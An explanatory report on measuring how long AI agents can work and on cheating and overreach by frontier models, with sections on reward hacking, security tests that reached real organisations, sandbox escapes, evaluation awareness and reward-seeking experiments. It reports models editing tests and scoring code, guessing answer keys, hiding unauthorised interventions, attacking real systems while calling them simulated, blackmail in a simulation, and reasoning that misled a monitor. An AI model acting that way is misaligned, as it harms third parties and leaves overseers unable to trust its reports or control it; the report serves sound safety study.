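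A curve with the same shape as METR's, drawn through the two October figures, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Each figure is placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. Two points are too few for a precise estimate, but the curve is flatter than the one for Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon is eight times its 80% horizon, compared with four times for Mythos Preview.

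Naam also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's results give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that charts based on benchmarks badly mislead people about real work.

The figures measure slightly different things, however. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field could be as much as ten times faster. If laboratory staff estimate how long they would need themselves, this difference alone could account for a factor of ten. Messier tasks could plausibly explain the remaining gap, which would be about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. The laboratory figures are still the better guide to what a researcher can delegate, because they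 come from work that someone wanted done.

### Following a plan for many steps

A model can fail a long task because it chooses a bad plan, lacks some knowledge, or makes a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the third cause. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, they told the model which words to look up, and the model had to add the numbers to a running total. The task requires correct execution over many turns but no planning or outside knowledge.

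Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. But accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To test whether the models' own mistakes caused this decline, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors it contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and making the model larger did not remove it.

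Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected by earlier mistakes and could carry out far more steps in a single turn. This is plausibly because language models tend to continue the pattern in their context, and a fresh calculation in the reasoning trace makes them less dependent on it.

Self-conditioning also means that one mistake raises the chance of the next, whereas the simplest calculations of compounding error assume that mistakes are independent. The trained agents that recovered from errors in DeepCoder-MT had an advantage because they could see from failed tests that something was wrong, while the running-total task gives no such feedback.

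### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) tests endurance in a less artificial setting. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops, and they rarely recovered.

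The researchers found no clear link between these failures and the point at which the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to be the main cause. The models date from early 2025 or before and are much weaker than current ones, so their profits matter little now. The variation between runs is more relevant, because a business owner gets only one run, which can go badly even when the average is good, and may not notice a forgotten order until the shelves are empty.

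### Open-ended research

Research rarely has a fixed endpoint, so METR has also compared agents and people by what they achieve for a given budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Six AI models started from an advanced entry and could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs.

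The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 produced a real speedup of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 produced about 1.5%. METR estimated, with high uncertainty, that it costs roughly $2,500 for humans to produce a 1% speedup. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but did not find many of them original.

The research group Epoch AI set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent one.

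The write-ups by GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also overstated the results. In training, a judge that grades only the final report may reward such overstatement. Outright cheating during evaluations is a further problem.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments, found a more favorable result. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, either a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

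The two results are compatible. *TasteVal* measures how much computation a researcher needs to make progress on a set task, and a model can excel at that by picking informative experiments from familiar options. Epoch AI asked the models for a method they did not know. The tests also used different models, but they suggest that success at one kind of research does not establish general research ability.

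METR's November update included two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the gap between models' coding and their judgment to reinforcement learning, which is easier to apply where a program can check the answer. The pattern fits that explanation, but people also find it harder to agree on grades for judgment tasks, which makes the test results less certain.

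### Three days on one conjecture

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem means that when a computer must read data piece by piece to answer a yes-or-no question, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads than a classical one on most random inputs. The company's research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof.

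This proof is stronger evidence of sustained work than a high benchmark score, because no published answer existed and a single serious gap would have made the proof fail. However, one successful run doesn't establish a success rate. It also doesn't give a time horizon, because nobody knows how long a human expert would have taken to produce the same proof.

The number of days an AI system runs is an unreliable measure of task length. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a demonstration in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. Much of this kind of work can be done in parallel. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because it wants to measure the difficulty of steps that depend on earlier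 ones.

### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning

From one model to the next, a developer may change the pretraining, the reinforcement learning, the harness and the amount of reasoning the model does when answering, so a longer time horizon reflects all of these changes. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to hold the rest constant.

More reasoning at the time of use accounts for some gains, but its effect depends on the task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro gained far more from it in mathematics than in software repair. This comparison does not separate the effect of more reasoning from the effect of training, because DeepSeek trained the model differently for each mode. The results of Sinha and colleagues have the same limitation, because reasoning models differ from ordinary ones both in their training and in how much they write.

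Performance on long tasks also depends on the harness. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and other tools around the model. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model often completes longer tasks in a better harness, and lists separating the model's contribution from the harness's as an open problem. METR found a small effect when it ran three models on its newer tasks with both its old and new evaluation software. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other. The change of software therefore probably doesn't explain much of METR's trend, but a harness built for a particular kind of work could still make a large difference.

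OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, allows a rough comparison of its models over time. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. By Lee's figures, the time horizon rose 90-fold between the two, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

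This is evidence that reinforcement learning contributed a lot, but it does not show exactly how much, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and distillation, and the harnesses improved over the same years. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out text on which to measure loss, a change of tokenizer may have affected the comparison, and Ord suspects that the shape of the loss graph is a measurement artifact. Loss improved markedly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so the latest gains cannot be attributed to post-training by the same reasoning.

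*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) considered whether much larger reinforcement learning runs would cause a sudden jump in ability. In a fast scenario, models would have reached an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Instead, the horizon's doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, without any very large jump. This is evidence against the idea that a larger run alone produces a leap in ability, though reinforcement learning may still have supplied much of the steady improvement.

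The distinction between pretraining and reinforcement learning has also become less clear, because a base model's training text can include reasoning traces, as OLMo-3's did. When those traces come from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the new base model gains some of the benefit of that training.

The cleanest evidence still comes from testing one model before and after reinforcement learning in the same harness. Surge AI did this with GLM 4.6, and Zhu and colleagues did it with much smaller models, but neither measured a time horizon. The equivalent test for a frontier model would use METR's tasks to evaluate several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run, with the same harness and token limit. A developer could do this with checkpoints it already has, but outsiders have only the finished model.

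## Cheating and overreach observed in frontier models

CHERRL planted a bias in the grader and watched for the policy to exploit it. Evaluators of frontier models have seen similar behavior without planting a bias, and some of it has affected real organizations. These cases involve systems that people use, but outsiders mainly see what a model did and seldom what its training rewarded.

### Tampering with tests and scoring code

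METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on software and AI research tasks. Some changed the tests or the scoring code, and others accessed an existing solution that METR used to check the models' work. METR had tried the tasks on people and agents beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear and cheating was difficult, so the models are unlikely to have misunderstood the tasks. They also disavowed such methods when METR asked about them.

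Asking a model not to cheat may do little to reduce reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, reports a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase could be due to chance if there were few runs, but the request clearly did not solve the problem.

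In September 2026, Anthropic published counts from its training runs. It used a language model to find rollouts in which the policy recognized a constraint, justified breaking it and then broke it. In 42% of the flagged rollouts, the policy reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In another 15.5%, it tried to guess the answer key. In one rollout, the policy concluded that the correct answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the key probably listed 6.

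The share of flagged rollouts fell during training from 4.1% to 2.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 3.4% to 2.0% for Claude Mythos 5. It stayed between about 2.4% and 2.9% for Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Training did not visibly strengthen the habit of arguing around constraints, but it didn't remove it either. If a policy does this in one rollout out of 40, a faulty grader has many chances to reward it.

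OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a reward model. According to MIRI's account, the reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned these creatures, and the policies trained on it learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of those outputs, and they picked up the habit too. This is unusually good evidence of a cause, because OpenAI could examine the reward model itself.

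Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorization in 19 of 20 runs of a simulated research project and hid 11 of these interventions. In one run, it altered files so that an experiment seemed to work, although it had not applied the intended change. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures and warn against using the results to rank models.

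### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's September assessment mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

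Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July. It considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company also told Congress the misconfiguration was the best explanation, and later retreated from this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. It now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

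Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5, which kept describing the real internet as an elaborate simulation. When Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then restarted the run from different points with edited evidence. In one test, it strengthened the signs that the target system was real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The share of traces in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as it did without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the original plan, and in 22% of these restarts the model looked for a simulated way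 to carry it out instead. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its behavior.

Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of restarts when the latest message restated which systems it was allowed to touch, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in much simpler tasks. It is a particular problem in long tasks, where the original instructions may be hundreds of turns old.

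An unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens trying to work out where it was and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. Fresh copies of the model classified 66% of its evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original trace. The model eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

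Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorization, the model said yes in 75% of answers, but when then asked who had granted it, the model always answered that it had none. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share in which the model engaged with the system from 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

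The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times. It considered the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its recorded thoughts.

Anthropic found no sign that the models in any of the incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents, or tried to conceal their actions. It considers the incidents more severe than misbehavior it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment.

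### Misconfiguration, instructions and rewards

The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they ignored signs that they had. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helps separate these questions because AISI gave the models internet access on purpose. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran seven models for a total of 122 attempts in July 2026 and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

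*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed up with simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly, so a fault in one company's test setup or training is unlikely to be the whole cause.

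Unclear instructions also contributed. None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Exame describes a similar gap in a milder case. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to demonstrate how to interact with web pages, invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a real police form. The instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but not submitting forms. Anthropic says the tip ended up as spam. A clearer prompt might have prevented this, as the operator's note did with Opus 4.7, but developers cannot list every action an agent should avoid.

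A model may also have had little reason during training to stop when a task is impossible. After the command failed, Opus 4.6 had no permitted way out. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit within four turns in every replay that started from the point where its target shut down. This suggests that pressure to finish played a part, but it does not show that a training reward created that pressure.

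In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning rollouts, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that its environment was simulated. Most of these rollouts came from a subset of computer-use tasks with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic looked for a reward that might explain the behavior but did not identify a root cause. The training environments were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in such environments may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

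On computer-use and website tasks of this kind, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. This counts against the idea that the rewards consistently encouraged the behavior. But behavior that becomes rarer in training tasks can still appear in unfamiliar situations. For this reason, researchers also deliberately reward cheating in experiments and look for wider effects.

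### Changes between model generations

Anthropic has tested several generations of Claude in simulated versions of these situations. In one test, the only solution to a security exercise lies outside the permitted systems. In another, the model cannot finish an ordinary software task without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. A third set of figures comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For this test, Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. The table shows how often each model misbehaved, in percent:

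| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to cross the simulated sandbox's boundary | Used credentials or files outside the weakened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 | |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 | |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 | |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 | |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 39 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 | |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | | | 5.1 |
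| Opus 5.5 | | | 3.3 |
| Mythos 5.2 | | | 3.1 |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% within the Mythos line is large, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only about four scenarios in 1,800. A low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate in a somewhat different situation. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the simulated sandbox, but it used forbidden credentials or files in 21% of scenarios in the weakened one. The absolute rates in the security exercise are probably too high, because an automated auditor tries to provoke bad behavior.

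Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to two changes in training. It fixed or removed environments where the policy could exploit the grader, and it added environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries. For example, it takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible to complete for a legitimate reason, and rewards the policy only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

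Anthropic had left such environments out of Mythos 5's training. It trained one version with a few early examples and another without them. The second version was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release. The company now calls the removal a mistake.

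A later comparison supports that judgment. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning, using a broader set of these environments. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is much closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison of successive models. But the test used only 12 scenarios, which Anthropic had built to draw biased reasoning out of Mythos 5 and other released models, so it may exaggerate the difference.

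### Suspicion of being tested

The newest models also suspect more often that they are being tested, which makes their better results harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

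Anthropic also looks for cases where a model suspects it is being tested but does not write this down. Investigators use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge decides whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a rate of 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Its main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

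A low overall rate of misbehavior can reveal little about how a model behaves in real use, because the model may behave better or worse when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3.1% of all scenarios. Its rate of misbehavior in the remaining 4% would be 78% if it misbehaves only when it isn't suspicious, and zero if it misbehaves only when it is. The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests, so this calculation is only an illustration.

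A model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had described at least part of the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such actions as important evidence of misalignment, because models also give invalid reasons for thinking real people are simulated.

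In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs, while several later models never did. According to Exame, Anthropic acknowledged that prior knowledge of the test could have affected the later models' results.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning trace led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the trace, the monitor flagged about 50%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

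### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic gives its overall judgment of Mythos 5 and an unreleased model in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the known forms of misalignment should cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from much of the remaining misalignment. The Japanese technology site ITmedia notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low".

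Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

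A low risk rating based on limited capabilities becomes harder to justify as models become more capable, even if their behavior in tests stays the same. To keep the rating for a much more capable model, Anthropic would need better evidence about the model's goals or better safeguards.

The review also describes a case of selective reporting. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and these led METR's reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers' access was also limited, as they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

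The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the incident involving Opus 4.6. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found all four incidents and no others of similar severity. Companies that search less or publish less will appear to have fewer problems, so readers cannot use these counts to compare developers. METR is now investigating the four incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

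## Experiments on what aims this training instils

A coding model with a high reward may be aiming to write a program that works, to pass the tests, or to win the approval of whatever grades it. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, all three aims produce the same behavior, so the reward is no evidence of which one the model has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can hack its reward without acting on such beliefs, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

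A model's aim matters when the grader is wrong or absent. A model that aims to produce a working program has a reason to write it properly even if nobody checks, but one that aims for reward may not.

### Rewarding cheating and looking for wider effects

In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in other ways too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model suggested that a bored user try random expired medications, and its ideas for making money involved theft and violence. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from one bad habit to many.

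A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues summarize this line of research as showing that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike the training tasks, because models learn to treat getting the grader's approval and doing the task as separate targets.

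One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or even requests cheating, so that a model that cheats is not disobeying. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* explains that this could work because a reward constrains a model's motives less than its actions, so trainers may be able to preserve good motives even in an environment that rewards bad actions. Højmark and colleagues call the protection partial and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which common countermeasures hid the misalignment until a particular context triggered it.

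A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find and named it Hacker Opus. Astral Codex Ten reports that it cheated on many benchmarks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

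This looks more like reward seeking than general malice. It could also be a habit triggered by signs of grading, without any belief about what the grader wants. To distinguish reward seeking from habit, researchers have to change the model's belief about what the grader wants while keeping the task the same.

A model's task score may not reveal the shortcuts it has learned. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests, or altering an exposed score field. In some cases, normal performance stayed level or improved as the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training.

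### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the model concluded that they were testing whether it would side with the grader or the users, and wrote its code the way the users preferred.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented memos, news articles and manuals written as though a certain fact were true. These synthetic documents described what the grader or someone else preferred, with about 4,600 documents for each preference. None showed a model acting on a preference, so the model had no behavior to copy.

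Most of the preferences concerned matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code. At first, each model learned about only one party's preference, and the results were ambiguous. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favor it too. The researchers then set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted style f and the users wanted the alternative, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

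$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where p_1 is the share of the first copy's programs that use style f, and p_2 is the same share for the second copy. If the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is ln 4 − ln(3/7), or about 2.2. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model had also leaned towards the grader, and this version had learned its new aim the least thoroughly.

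### Checkpoints from one o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how much the models favoured one over the other changed comparatively little between checkpoints. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on more realistic agentic programming.

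Another experiment replaced style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with the gap calculated from these rounded rates:

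| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest. Its behaviour changed greatly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint's behaviour again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

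In one reasoning trace, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but predicted that the grader's unit tests would reject an admission that it could not finish. It made a commitment and planned in the same passage to break it.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by RLVR until they cheated by editing the unit tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to edit them. The smaller increase for Kimi K2.5 also shows that similar training can affect one model much less than another.

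### Other explanations for the o3 result

Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase and found none that adequately accounted for it. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often, but either should also have widened the gaps between the other parties, which changed little. A model with more practice on graded tasks might also recall facts about graders more readily when it sees a coding problem, and then act on the grader's preference because that was the one it remembered. One late-checkpoint trace fits this explanation, since the model recalled only the grader's preferred quotation marks and used them.

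The evidence also comes from one run, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo-3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. OLMo-3 may not have become a reward seeker, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret. Together, the experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning can increase reward seeking, but not that it always does.

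Counting what models write about their graders would have missed most of the change in o3. On tests designed to provoke reward seeking, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. Internal measurements may be more sensitive. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that information about the grader affected what a frontier model did.

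### How selection spreads a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be any property of a model's behavior, such as checking its work or reasoning about its grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures on a trait, so that researchers can test explanations they had previously argued about in words.

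Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) present a closely related framework in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They derive a form of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Here the population is the set of rollouts a policy might produce, and reward takes the place of reproductive success.

The idea is easiest to follow for a single task. Let z be 1 if a rollout has the trait and 0 if not, and suppose an update multiplies each rollout's probability by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is the size of the update. The share of rollouts with the trait, z̄, then changes by

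$$\Delta\bar z=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)=\eta\,\bar z(1-\bar z)(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where r̄₁ is the average reward of rollouts with the trait and r̄₀ that of rollouts without it. Suppose 20% of rollouts contain reasoning about the grader and earn 0.70 on average, while the rest earn 0.45. With η = 0.5, one update raises the trait's share by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.02, to 22%.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward. If a model tends to think about its grader in the same rollouts in which it carefully checks its code, the checking may earn the reward, but training reinforces both. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and in language models trained with GRPO, their estimates closely tracked the measured changes in traits. Trait hitchhiking also fits the CHERRL experiments, where policies tended to exploit a planted bias sooner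 if the feature it rewarded had accompanied good answers from the start.

In the formula, a trait's gain also depends on how common the trait is before the update. A trait that appears in 1% of rollouts, with the same reward advantage, gains only about a tenth of a percentage point from the same update. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar pattern, in which behaviors that are common before reinforcement learning have a lasting head start.

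### Why varied training could favor reward seeking

A real update also changes the model's behavior on other tasks, because all tasks use the same weights. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward seeking. As the number of environments grows, the model gets less practice at tricks that work in only one of them, while it can still practice a general strategy in all of them.

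Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each update that uses a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.01. A local trick starts with a weight of 1 and reward seeking with 0.001. In a run with one environment, both grow by the same factor, so the trick's weight stays 1,000 times as large. If the run is split evenly across ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick is used in 100 updates and reaches a weight of 2.7. Reward seeking is used in all 1,000 updates and reaches 21, nearly eight times the weight of any one trick.

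*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a more careful toy model. Even when reward seeking starts out very rare, enough variety makes it dominant by the end of training. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

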